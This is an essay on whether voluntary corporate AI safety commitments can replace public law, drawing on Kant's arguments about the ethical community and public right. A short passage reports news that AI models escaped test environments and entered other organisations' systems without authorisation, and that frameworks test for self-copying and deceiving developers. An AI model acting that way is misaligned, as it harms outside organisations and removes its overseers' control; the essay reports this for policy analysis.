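# Can Voluntary Corporate Safety Commitments Replace Public Institutions in AI Safety?

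## What is being asked, and three ways to keep AI companies safe

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises by companies to take precautions with the AI models they build, such as testing them for dangerous abilities before release or guarding them against theft. No law requires companies to make these promises or punishes them merely for breaking them. Governments in Washington, London and Seoul have collected several sets of these promises since 2023, and companies have published others on their own. A few legislatures have passed binding rules on the same subject.

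Politicians, companies and outside experts disagree about whether companies' voluntary promises can replace public institutions. A public institution here means a body or rule that has authority over all the companies concerned, whether or not they agree to it, and is backed by sanctions.

### The companies and the harms

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An exact definition is hard because the frontier moves. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of 2024 defined frontier AI relative to other models, as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), part of an online archive of AI laws and policies, contains the full text. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), held in the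 same archive as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Because a fixed threshold becomes outdated, a state department must review the definitions every year.

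The harms at issue here are rarer and larger than those covered by the promises about bias, privacy or the labelling of AI-made images. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the safety policies of twelve companies and finds that most of them cover three dangers: a model could help someone make a biological weapon, help someone carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research by doing the work of human experts. Some companies also test whether a model could copy itself across servers and keep itself running, or deceive its developers about its aims.

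California's lawmakers defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) use a similar threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, and note that this matches the top tier in China's plan for natural disasters.

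Most of the people who would suffer such a harm have no dealings with the company that caused it. Someone who distrusts a chatbot's maker can stop using the chatbot, but cannot opt out of an epidemic it helped cause. Theft also puts outsiders at risk, because a thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training, can run the model without its maker's safeguards. One company's poor security can therefore undo much of the care that other companies take.

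Milder cases have already happened. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from environments meant for testing and then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. OpenAI now faces a class action over one breach, at the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality, and it is the standard reason for doubting that a company's dealings with its customers will keep it careful.

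### The promises so far

The main promises, in order of date:

- July 2023: seven companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights, and nine more companies had signed by July 2024, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, record.
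- September 2023 onwards: companies began to publish safety frameworks, policies setting out which model capabilities call for which safeguards, and METR counted twelve of them by December 2025.
- May 2024: sixteen organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later.
- August 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met US officials at the White House, and the result was a new voluntary framework for frontier models, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
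- September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, signed their own set of safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. Zhang and colleagues count five new signatories to the updated version of July 2025.

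The Seoul commitments are the most specific of the joint promises about when a company should stop. Each signatory agreed to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, in France in February 2025. The text has eight points under three outcomes: managing risk, being accountable for it, and being open about it.

The part on managing risk is the most substantial. A company assesses the risks of its models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, meaning levels of severe risk that would be intolerable without adequate mitigation. It explains how it will keep risk below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. The signatories "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk low enough. For accountability, companies assign people and resources to carrying out the commitments. For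 openness, they report publicly on how they do so, except where that would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share such details with trusted bodies, including their home governments.

Under the pledge to stop, each company sets its own thresholds, with its government's input only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether the remaining risk is below them. The signatories may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly. Twenty companies making the same pledge could therefore each stop at a different point. The summit in France did little to narrow these differences. Wilhelm (2025) writes in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* that speakers there focused more on the benefits of AI than on its risks, which left the future of the commitments uncertain.

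The companies' own frameworks set specific thresholds. In the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in December 2025, one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. Once a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and its safeguards on release. OpenAI used two levels. It would hold back a model at the "High" level until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development, whether or not it planned a release. METR found conditions for halting development in only eight of the twelve policies.

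### What "substitute" can mean

People who ask whether promises can substitute for law may mean quite different things. The Biden administration, which collected the 2023 commitments, meant them to stand in until law came. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues. When more companies signed, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action".

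A stand-in only has to be better than nothing until a law passes, and it must not delay that law. The wait can be long. The government later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out. In September 2026, Duball described Congress as still at an impasse over federal legislation.

A different aim is to replace law permanently, with companies policing themselves and no statute planned to follow. President Trump came close to this position when he signed the 2026 accord. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and he continues to oppose federal legislation. The accord's wording is less definite, since it allows for the measures to become law later.

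Another view is that companies' promises can make law unnecessary if they work well. The case for leaving companies alone then depends on their record, and a bad record would renew the case for law. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads the accord somewhat like this, as keeping a tougher federal regime possible "if ultimately needed". But judging the record requires being able to see it. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so it made reporting compulsory.

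Evidence for one of these claims may give little support to another. If every company kept every promise for three years, that would be a good reason to trust promises as a stopgap. It would be a much weaker reason to do without law permanently, because the temptation to break promises may grow as the models become more valuable.

### Conscience, association and law

Promises and statutes are not the only options, and "self-regulation" is a loose word that covers two arrangements.

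One way is for each company to act on its own conscience. It decides what counts as dangerous, writes its own rules and checks its own conduct. A safety framework that a company adopts unprompted is an example. The company may have good reason to revise the framework as knowledge of the risks changes, but it doesn't need anyone else's consent to do so. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

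An association is a body or pact that companies can choose to join and are free to leave. Its members accept common rules and may share information or review one another's conduct, but they have no power over companies that stay outside. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members Wang and colleagues list as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, is a full example. The Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord are looser ones. A government can host the signing of such a pact without turning it into law, because the pact still doesn't bind companies that decline to sign. For example, the White House commitments of 2023 did not bind xAI, which never signed them.

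Public law binds every company in its jurisdiction, even those that object. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery. Violations carry civil penalties. New York has passed a similar law. China requires many providers of generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, although Zhang and colleagues note that the Chinese rules deal mainly with content and security and much less with catastrophe.

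A fuller version exists only as a proposal. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, wants the federal government to set binding standards and send examiners to check each developer. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but the government would still make the final decision on whether a developer had met its obligations. OpenAI also argues for a federal role in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, where it credits the government with "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", such as access to classified intelligence. But a government could lend these resources to a voluntary scheme without having authority over companies that refuse to take part.

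Actual arrangements are often mixed. Under SB 53, the company still writes the rules and the state punishes it for breaking them, which is enforced self-regulation. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a provider of the most capable models that does not sign must show by other means that it meets its binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. In the United States, even a plain promise can have legal consequences. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, warned that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, could pursue a company that failed to keep its public commitments. The violation would be misleading the public, so a company that had promised nothing would not run that risk.

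The mixture also makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement in companies' frameworks was voluntary. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) records that five leading companies published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, though the institute still judged that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

### Where Kant fits

The eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant treated association and law separately. He argued that even a good person needs an ethical community, a union of people under shared laws of virtue, but that nobody may force another to join it. That makes it an association in the terms used above. His argument for public law concerns rights. He held that without a common authority, each person enforces his own view of what he is owed, so even well-disposed people are not secure against one another.

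Kant thought that virtuous people still needed fellowship of a kind that coercion would spoil, so his view that individual virtue is insufficient does not show that he favours regulation. Applied to AI companies, that argument points towards something like the Frontier Model Forum. A Kantian case for a statute like SB 53 has to rest on the argument about rights. Both arguments also require showing that what Kant said about persons holds for corporations.

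## Kant's argument that a virtuous person still needs an ethical community

Most of Kant's moral philosophy concerns a single person deciding what to do. In his view, each person's own reason supplies the moral law, and nobody needs God, or anything else outside himself, to recognise a duty or to have a motive for doing it. Kant repeats this on the first page of *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793), also translated as *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason*. In Part Three, however, he argues that a good person has a duty to unite with others, because goodness that people pursue separately is never secure. The core of the argument is on pages 93 to 102 of volume 6 of the standard German edition.

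### The argument in seven steps

The first two steps come from earlier parts of the book and the rest from Part Three.

1. People tend to put self-interest before duty while still recognising duty. Kant calls this tendency radical evil, meaning evil at the root, which need not be extreme. Human nature also contains good predispositions, as Lo Re explains in *Publicly Committed to the Good* (2020). The fault lies in the order of priority: a person accepts the moral law but allows himself occasional exceptions when it conflicts with what he wants. Kant holds that each person brings this on himself by a free choice and is therefore to blame for it.

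2. Each person has to reverse that order for himself. Kant calls this the change of heart, and describes it as a revolution in someone's way of thinking, since gradual reform would not be enough. God may help in some mysterious way, but no other human being can make the change for him. Nor does it make him perfect. It puts him on a road of constant effort from bad to better.

3. Someone who has changed his heart is still in danger, and the danger comes from living among other people. On his own he has few needs and meets them calmly. He worries about being poor only because others might think him poor and despise him for it. Envy, greed and the desire for power start as soon as he has company. His companions need not be wicked or set him a bad example. In Kant's words, "it suffices that they are at hand".

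4. Good will on every side does not remove the danger. Without a principle that unites them, well-meaning people fall into disagreement and drift away from their common goal. Kant calls this condition the ethical state of nature. In it, each person lays down the moral law for himself and is the only judge of whether he has kept it.

5. The highest moral good is a good common to all human beings, and nobody can bring it about by perfecting himself. It would take a union of well-disposed people working towards the same end.

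6. People therefore have a duty to leave the ethical state of nature and form such a union, the ethical community. Kant thinks this duty is unlike any other, because the human race owes it to itself. Ordinary duties also concern things that we know we can do, whereas nobody knows whether a union of all humanity is within our power.

7. Besides giving laws to each individual, reason raises what Kant calls a "banner of virtue" (a "flag" in other translations). All who love the good can gather around it, under public laws of virtue that nobody enforces by coercion.

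Palmquist (2009), in *Kant's Religious Argument for the Existence of God*, points out that Kant hardly argues for the idea that rational beings have a common good. Apparently Kant took it as true by definition, since a species would be irrational to promote as its highest good something that only some of its members shared. A reader who rejects this idea loses the basis for the duty that the human race owes to itself. He could still accept that he ought to protect his own virtue by joining with others, because that follows from the danger of living among them.

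### How people without bad intentions corrupt each other

Kant's explanation rests mainly on people's habit of judging how well they are doing by comparing themselves with others. According to Martinazzo (2025), in *The Community Aspect of Kant's Virtuous Circle Between Ethics and Politics*, they at first want only to be equal, but this turns into a wish to be superior. In the next stage, which Merritt describes in *Mendelssohn and Kant on Human Progress*, people's attachment to running their own lives leads them to see other people's activity as a threat. They resist it and expect others to resist them in the same way. Suppose two neighbours, neither of them greedy at first, each want only to avoid falling behind. Each mistakes the other's precautions for an attempt to get ahead and responds in kind.

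Kant also describes the ethical state of nature as an open conflict "between principles of virtue", which means that sincere people can work against each other even if none of them is envious. Palmquist connects this to the privacy of motives. People can't see why others choose as they do, so they can't be sure that their ideas of duty are consistent.

Wood, in *Religion, Ethical Community and the Struggle Against Evil*, concludes that the source of evil is social. Palmquist objects that nobody would then be responsible for his own bad choices, an outcome Kant repeatedly warns against. On Palmquist's reading, evil begins in each person's free choice, and society only explains why it persists. He adds that if society were the source, the obvious remedy would be to become a hermit. Wood had noticed this too, and both agree that Kant rejects that remedy. Jonathan Bennett, who put Kant's book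 into plain English as *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason*, sees no contradiction in saying that a person's moral situation can depend enormously on the people around him and that he is still ultimately to blame for it.

Palmquist's reading fits the earlier parts of the book better, because Kant says there that each person makes the corrupting choice himself. On this reading, an ethical community can make it easier for members to stay good, but it can't change their hearts for them.

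### Why nobody may force anyone to join

Kant argues that people have a duty to join the ethical community, but he insists that nobody may force them to. The state's laws govern outward actions. A court can make a man repay a debt, but it can't make him do so because he thinks it right. The laws of virtue concern that motive, so a union under them whose members joined because of a threat would be a contradiction in terms.

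Kant also gives citizens a right to stay in the ethical state of nature. He writes "woe to the legislator" who tries to create a virtuous society by force, because such a legislator will achieve the opposite and make the state less secure. But Kant thought that people may force one another to live under public law, since it protects their rights.

Each person therefore has a real duty to join but must be free to neglect it. Lo Re leaves open how members should regard people who neglect it. Refusing to join might be irrational, or it might be a kind of moral recklessness, since the outsider chooses to remain at risk of relapsing into evil.

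Members may organise their union as they like, provided its rules do not contradict their duties as citizens. Kant expected no such conflict in a genuine ethical community, but the condition means that membership exempts nobody from the law.

### God as lawgiver, and the church

Kant argues that any community needs laws that its members can regard as the commands of a common lawgiver. In a state, the people themselves can be the lawgiver, because the laws only limit each person's outward freedom so that it is compatible with everyone else's. But the laws of an ethical community concern motives, which no assembly can see or judge. Its lawgiver must be "one who knows the heart" and can give each person what his actions are worth, which Kant says is the concept of God.

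But God's will does not create these duties. If they bound people only because God had commanded them, people would be obeying an external ruler instead of acting from virtue. People regard their duties as God's commands because they already recognise them as duties. This matches the definition Wood quotes from later in the book, where religion is the recognition of all our duties as divine commands. Kant also presupposes God as a higher being who brings people's efforts together, because their separate efforts are not enough to produce a union of all humanity.

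Human beings can only approximate such a union, and Kant calls the approximation a church. He asks how anyone could build something perfectly straight from such crooked wood. The invisible church is the idea of all upright people under God's moral government, and the visible church is an actual union of people that tries to match it. Nobody may sit back and leave the work to providence, because each person must act as though everything depended on him. Kant gives four marks of the true visible church:

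- Universality: its basic principles must lead towards a single church for everyone, whatever its members' differences on inessential points.
- Purity: moral motives alone hold it together, free of superstition and fanaticism.
- Freedom: its members relate to one another, and the church relates to the state, as in a republic. No hierarchy rules it, and nobody may appeal to private inspiration.
- Unchangeableness: its founding principles stay fixed, though it may change its administrative rules as circumstances require.

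Every actual church falls short of this. Lo Re suggests using the marks to judge how good an ethical society is, much as one might judge how just a state is. To count as an ethical society at all, a body must at least aim at a faith that rests on reason and that everyone could share. A church that treats its own history and statutes as the only way to salvation does not qualify.

Kant says the ethical community must be universal because two ethical societies that remain apart are in an ethical state of nature towards each other, with all its defects. Each again judges its own conduct. Even a large and sincere group is therefore only a particular society working towards the ethical community.

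### Joining as assurance and as public commitment

Kant says that people must unite but says little about how uniting helps. To explain how, Lo Re compares the ethical state of nature with the juridical state of nature, Kant's term for life without public law, and identifies two benefits of leaving the ethical one, assurance and publicity.

Assurance means good reason to believe that others will keep to a rule if you do. In the juridical case, people have no enforceable obligation to respect each other's rights until they have this assurance. Thomas Hobbes had described the state of nature as a war of everyone against everyone. Kant corrected this to a state of war, in which the problem is the insecurity of having to stay armed even if no one is fighting.

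Lo Re applies this to ethics. Outside an ethical community, people have no assurance against one another's tendency to evil. By joining, a person can assure others that she intends to uphold the good. A virtuous person who stays outside may never relapse, but this would be a matter of luck. She may also come to think her efforts are futile if they are not part of a common effort.

The publicity reading starts from the flag of virtue. Someone in the ethical state of nature may already be committed to the good, but only privately, and joining an ethical community makes the commitment public. Lo Re raises the objection that this announcement may be empty, since hardly anyone would announce that he was not committed to the good. He answers that membership strengthens members' responsibility to one another. They can now ask why someone who claims to belong isn't living by the community's standards.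 The commitment also becomes stronger in the person's own eyes, because he knows that others share it.

The reasons behind the commitment must also be public. If the community's faith rested partly on private revelation, a member could appeal to that revelation whenever a duty became inconvenient and still claim to be committed to the good. Members cannot excuse themselves this way when everyone can examine the reasons. For Kant, those reasons come from morality itself, not from historical events that some people have never heard of.

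Lo Re suggests that such a society could coordinate its members' charity, advise them on what their duties require in particular cases, and watch for lying and self-deception. It might shun a member caught in a lie. Lo Re admits that the advisory role is not prominent in Kant's text, but it helps explain why Kant compares the two states of nature so closely, since in both people lack an authority that can settle what each person's duty is.

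This is a plausible account of how a voluntary union could help, but such a union offers weaker assurance than law does. A legal authority gives people a reason to comply even when they do not want to. Members of an ethical community can rely only on each other's sincerity, which Kant says nobody can observe, so in practice they would have to judge it by conduct. A public commitment therefore gives members much more assurance when they can also see what the person does.

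### Whether a species can make moral progress

In *Jerusalem* (1783), the philosopher Moses Mendelssohn, a friend of Kant's, argued that individuals can make progress but humankind as a whole only fluctuates within fixed limits. He was answering G. E. Lessing, who had pictured humankind as a single pupil educated by providence.

Kant called Mendelssohn's view abderitism. Merritt traces the name to the ancient city of Abdera, whose citizens were known for stupidity although the philosopher Democritus came from there. According to abderitism, one person can become wise while everyone around him stays foolish. If that is right, Kant's special duty has no object, because the good of the species is only the sum of individual successes.

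Merritt's paper replies to the Kant scholar Paul Guyer, who argued in 2020 that Kant's own theory of freedom commits him to Mendelssohn's view. In Guyer's account, moral progress consists in freely adopting the right ends, which nobody can do for someone else. A person who is free to choose good also remains free to choose evil later. The progress of the species could then only be the sum of individual advances and relapses, and nothing guarantees that this sum will grow.

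Merritt answers that Guyer misreads the change of heart. Kant describes it as an "unalterable decision" that makes a person receptive to the good. How far the person then advances depends on an ethical community, or at least a decent approximation of one, so individual progress depends on the progress of the species. Even if every human being had a change of heart on the same day, they would still be a collection of well-disposed individuals and not yet a community. To form one, they would have to act together as a single agent and stop thinking of virtue as a private achievement.

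The word "unalterable" is a problem for this reply. Merritt takes it to mean that a person who finds the path of progress can't leave it. But Part Three opens with a well-disposed man who is always in danger of falling back under the dominion of evil. If he couldn't fall back, the ethical community would serve to speed his progress, and it would be hard to explain why Kant describes him as in danger.

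The reply also depends on a premise about providence, that nature equips every creature to develop its capacities fully. Eighteenth-century German writers on progress, including Mendelssohn, generally accepted this. Kant argued that human beings, by living together, create conditions that hinder their own development as rational beings. If they can still develop fully, as the premise implies, the species must be able to change those conditions. This is a good argument against Mendelssohn, who shared the premise, but it has little force for a reader who doesn't.

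Such a reader can still accept the more modest claim that a person's chances of staying good depend partly on conditions he shares with others and can't change alone. This claim doesn't assume that the species is an agent or that progress is certain. It gives individuals a reason to form associations, but it doesn't establish the universal duty that Kant wanted.

### Whether politics must come first

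In a parenthesis at the start of Part Three, Kant says that human beings could never create an ethical community without a political one as its basis, but he hardly explains the remark. Martinazzo takes it to mean that political progress comes logically before moral progress. A state is necessary for an ethical community but not sufficient.

Several passages support this order. Kant says that people can live in a state while remaining in the ethical state of nature, and that even a nation of intelligent devils could form a state. He never says that people could leave the ethical state of nature while living without public law. Martinazzo explains the order by arguing that a state keeps the peace and allows people to deal with one another, so that culture and public debate can develop. Martinazzo calls this relationship a virtuous circle, because virtuous citizens support the state in return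 by obeying the law even where no judge or police officer could catch them.

Kant's argument does not make all morality depend on politics, since he held that a person can act morally anywhere, even in a nation of devils. The commentator James DiCenso wrote in 2011 that there would be no autonomy without law in some form, which Martinazzo thinks goes too far. Martinazzo accepts the narrower claim in DiCenso's 2012 commentary that political conditions affect people's ability to realise moral laws collectively. An individual can do his duty under any government or none, but a community whose members support each other's virtue needs peace.

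Martinazzo's earlier article, *Is the political community a precondition for the establishment of an ethical community?* (2022), reports Palmquist's opposing view that Kant radically separated religious organisation from political organisation. Palmquist also objects to treating religious reform as a step towards a political goal. Other scholars make the political condition stricter. They argue that the ethical community would require perpetual peace among states, not merely one well-ordered state, because it is to include all of humanity.

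The narrower version of Martinazzo's claim is the most convincing. Kant's parenthesis is explicit, and people who fear violence from their neighbours have difficulty building trust. Kant's failure to mention the reverse order is weaker evidence, because he may not have considered it. In any case, the political order he had in mind supports the ethical community from outside and has no part in creating it.

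### Whether the argument needs God

Palmquist thinks that it does. He complains that commentators write a great deal about the "ethical community" and little about the church, although Kant uses the first term only as a starting point. In Palmquist's reconstruction, Kant is offering a new argument for belief in God:

1. The human species has a collective duty to promote its highest good.
2. Fulfilling this duty requires a community that unites people who each give themselves the moral law.
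3. We don't know how individuals could achieve this, yet the species must be able to do it, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible.
4. Reason must therefore presuppose a higher moral being who can complete the work.

This is a reason for belief, not a proof. Kant denied that anyone could prove God's existence. Palmquist adds that people must still do their part, since God can't make anyone's will conform to the moral law, but that all our efforts are wasted if there is no God.

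Michalson (2020), in *The Ambiguity of Kant's Concept of the Visible Church*, doubts that God has much of a role in Kant's ethical community. He starts from a remark by Kant's biographer Manfred Kuehn, who found the claim that the community must be under God "a bit strained". God commands only what reason already commands, so human beings share in making the law they obey. Eight years earlier, Kant had described such a community as the "kingdom of ends", an ideal union of rational beings who all legislate for one another, and had barely mentioned God. He also called the historical faith of the churches a "vehicle" for moral faith and suggested that people might eventually be able to do without it. Michalson concludes that the references to God may be unnecessary and that, over the long term, Kant's account moves in a secular direction.

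Michalson also reports the objection that God may be needed to harmonise many separate wills, since this could require more than each person can achieve by reasoning well. The objection is close to Palmquist's view and identifies the part of the argument that removing God weakens most.

Wood's position is harder to classify. *The Ethical Community and the Church* (2020), a chapter of his book on Kant and religion, keeps the divine lawgiver and describes existing churches as having failed in their vocation but capable of reform. Merritt, however, lists Wood's earlier article among attempts to explain Kant's ideal in worldly terms by comparing it to friendship.

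The first four steps of Kant's argument don't mention God, apart from the possible help with the change of heart. People can become rivals by comparing themselves with each other or disagreeing about virtue whether or not God exists, and making a commitment public could help them either way. Kant also needs God to judge motives and to turn scattered efforts into a union of all humanity. A smaller association that judges only conduct needs to do neither. It would be a partial society in Kant's sense, and its members would have no guarantee that their efforts would ever combine into something larger.

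### What kind of institution the argument supports

Kant gives good people a reason to form a public association with shared standards, and to let other members question them about how well they meet them. If the argument carries over to AI companies, it favours a single association open to every company that accepts its rules over separate groups. By Kant's reasoning, the Chinese signatories of 2024 and the American signatories of the 2026 accord are still in an ethical state of nature towards each other, even if every member of both groups is sincere.

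Kant's argument doesn't require inspectors or fines, but it isn't a reason to oppose them either. His ban on coercion in the ethical community protects people's freedom to pursue virtue for its own sake. A law that requires a company to test a model or report an accident regulates what the company does, whatever its motives. An executive who cited Kant's ban to oppose such a law would be confusing the ethical community with the state.

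In the parenthesis about politics, Kant meant that an ethical community needs a state with laws and courts. AI companies already operate under such states, so the remark does not show that AI needs its own statute. It does count against treating a voluntary association as a replacement for public authority in general, since he thought the association could not come into existence without a state.

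Removing God also leaves a practical difficulty. Kant objected that in the ethical state of nature each person is his own judge. Members of a human association can agree on general principles and still disagree about what those principles require in a particular case. They can advise and try to persuade one another, but if that fails, the association cannot impose an answer on a member who prefers to leave.

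## Why good intentions do not settle who decides what is safe

Kant looked to public law to settle disagreements that persuasion cannot. His *Doctrine of Right*, the first part of the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), covers only what people may force one another to do. In it, he argued that people who cannot avoid each other must live under public law "however well disposed" they are. If he was right, a company's good intentions, even if nobody doubts them, do not entitle it to decide for everyone else how much danger is acceptable.

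### Life without public law

People in the juridical state of nature can trade, marry and keep promises, and they need not be violent, but they have nobody whose decision they must all accept. Each person has a right "to do what seems right and good" to him, whatever others think.

In Kant's view, every person is born with one right, the right to be free from constraint by other people's choices as far as everyone else can have the same freedom. People have to acquire their other rights, such as the right to a field or to what someone promised in a contract. In *Three Defects in the State of Nature*, a chapter on Kant's political philosophy, Ripstein (2009) gives three separate reasons why acquired rights cannot fully hold without a state.

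One reason is that acquiring something is one-sided. Someone who fences off an unowned field gives everyone else a new duty to keep off it, even while he is away. Kant holds that one person's will is not a law for anyone else, so the fence binds other people only if everyone, through a common authority, has given individuals the power to acquire land this way.

Another reason is the lack of assurance, which Kant discusses at 6:256 (volume 6, page 256 of the standard German edition). If I left other people's things alone without assurance that they would do the same with mine, I would be letting them use what is mine for their own ends, which I have no obligation to do. A kind person might hold back anyway, but nobody has a duty to assume that other people are kind. Hobbes worried that whoever kept a bargain first might be cheated. Ripstein reads Kant as making a moral point instead, that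 nobody may compel another person to serve his purposes one-sidedly. A public authority gives assurance mainly by guaranteeing that an owner gets back what someone took from him, or its value.

The last reason is that somebody has to judge how a rule applies to a particular case, because a rule for applying it would need a further rule, and so on without end. Two neighbours may disagree in good faith about which side of a tree their boundary runs on, and neither has a duty to give way. If one gives way to avoid a quarrel, the result depends on who was stronger or cared more. Varden, in *Leaving the State of Nature*, imagines two people who reach the best fishing spot on a mountain lake at the same moment. There is no objectively correct answer to who may fish there, but they need an answer that binds them both.

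Kant thinks these problems require a legislature, an executive and courts. A court can make mistakes, but its decision is final because it has public authority to decide for everyone. Ripstein argues that a private association cannot replace these institutions, because its members can give it only the powers they already have and can leave when their aims change.

Kant concludes that when people cannot avoid one another, they may force each other to live together under public law. He says that people without such law "do each other no wrong" by feuding, but they do wrong "in the highest degree" by choosing to remain without it (6:307).

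Most of this concerns property and contracts, whereas an AI catastrophe would threaten people's lives. Ripstein says that the assurance argument covers only acquired rights, because people may defend their own bodies with or without a state. The argument about judgement also applies to bodily rights, since Varden notes that the same kind of dispute arises over them. People have to settle how much risk one person may impose on another, and Ripstein argues that this requires an objective standard, such as the care a reasonable person would take. If each person only had to try their best, other people's safety would depend on that person's abilities and opinions. By the same reasoning, a company that has sincerely tried to assess a model's dangers may still not have taken enough care, and its opinion cannot settle whether it has.

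Courts can already decide, after an accident, what reasonable care required of an AI company. Under Kant's argument, the company's own judgment on this is not final, but the argument leaves open whether courts that rule afterwards are enough. Courts are least adequate for the harms at issue here, because a remedy assures people by restoring what they lost, and no court can restore thousands of lives.

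### Radical evil or honest disagreement

Scholars disagree about why Kant thought that well-disposed people need law. *Coercion and the State* (Varden 2011) sorts them into two camps. One camp sees the state as a sensible response to human failings such as bias, ignorance and passion. The other, which includes Ripstein and Varden, holds that even faultless people could not settle their rights privately. The summary of *Kant's Non-Voluntarist Conception of Political Obligations* (Varden 2008) gives the strongest form of this second view, that people would need civil society even if nobody ever gave in to temptation.

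Varden's 2011 article reviews a commentary by B. Sharon Byrd and Joachim Hruschka, who belong to the first camp. They think questions of right have correct answers in the state of nature, and that people could find them by reasoning carefully if self-interest and limited knowledge didn't get in the way. Each person must therefore presume that others are bad until they provide security by submitting to coercive law. This presumption comes from a Latin maxim that Kant quotes at 6:307. In an earlier article, Byrd and Hruschka connected it to radical evil.

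Ripstein thinks the maxim needs no theory of human evil. He argues that without the presumption, people's rights would depend on the motives of whoever they happened to deal with. Varden relies on 6:312, where Kant denies that experience of human violence, or any other fact, makes public coercion necessary. She also asks why countries have such different legal systems if each question of right has one correct answer. She says that if I have reason to fear an attack from someone, I may defend myself against him, but it doesn't follow that I may force him to join a state.

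Byrd and Hruschka have better support in the *Naturrecht Feyerabend*, a student's notes on lectures Kant gave in 1784. There Kant says a civil state would be unnecessary if people could count on one another to be just and all had "the same insight into right and the same good will". Ripstein replies that the notes do not represent Kant's considered view. The published book is the better guide because Kant wrote it himself, thirteen years later, and addressed the question directly.

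Even the notes give little support to a company that relies on its good intentions, because the people they describe share both the same good will and the same insight into right. Well-meaning people who disagree about what is right do not fit that description, so they would still need a state.

How much a company's record matters depends on which reading is right. If law is a precaution against bad motives, years of careful conduct are at least relevant, although Byrd and Hruschka think that only submission to law removes the presumption. If the problem is that one party judges for everyone, as Ripstein and Varden argue, even a perfect record doesn't solve it. Their reading fits 6:312 better and is also harder for companies to answer.

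### Angels and anarchists

James Madison, one of the framers of the US constitution, wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." The philosopher Gregory Kavka disputed this in his 1995 article *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*. According to a summary on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argued that morally flawless people can still have legitimate conflicts of interest. For example, two doctors might each want the last dose of a drug for a different patient, and both patients might have a fair claim to it.

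The blogger is not persuaded, and asks why people who never act wrongly would need a state. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy argues that because a state consists of people, people who are too selfish to keep the air clean voluntarily will probably be too selfish to provide good government. Together, the two posts suggest that a state is unnecessary if people are good and will be run badly if they are bad.

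The dilemma leaves out good people who disagree. They would not corrupt a government but could still use one to settle their disputes. In a reply to the philosopher Robert Hanna, who reads Kant as an anarchist, Baxley similarly argues that even "Kantian angels" would need a state to protect their external freedom and promote justice.

A. John Simmons, a philosophical anarchist in the tradition of John Locke, challenges the state's authority more directly. He separates whether a state does good from whether it has a right to be obeyed, and thinks that only a person's consent can give it that right. He also denies that one-sided acts are as troubling as Kant supposed. Ripstein quotes his ordinary examples of such acts, which include making a will, taking over a public tennis court, registering a patent, and buying a rare stamp that others were saving up for. Each limits what other people can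 do, but nobody thinks it needs everyone's authorisation.

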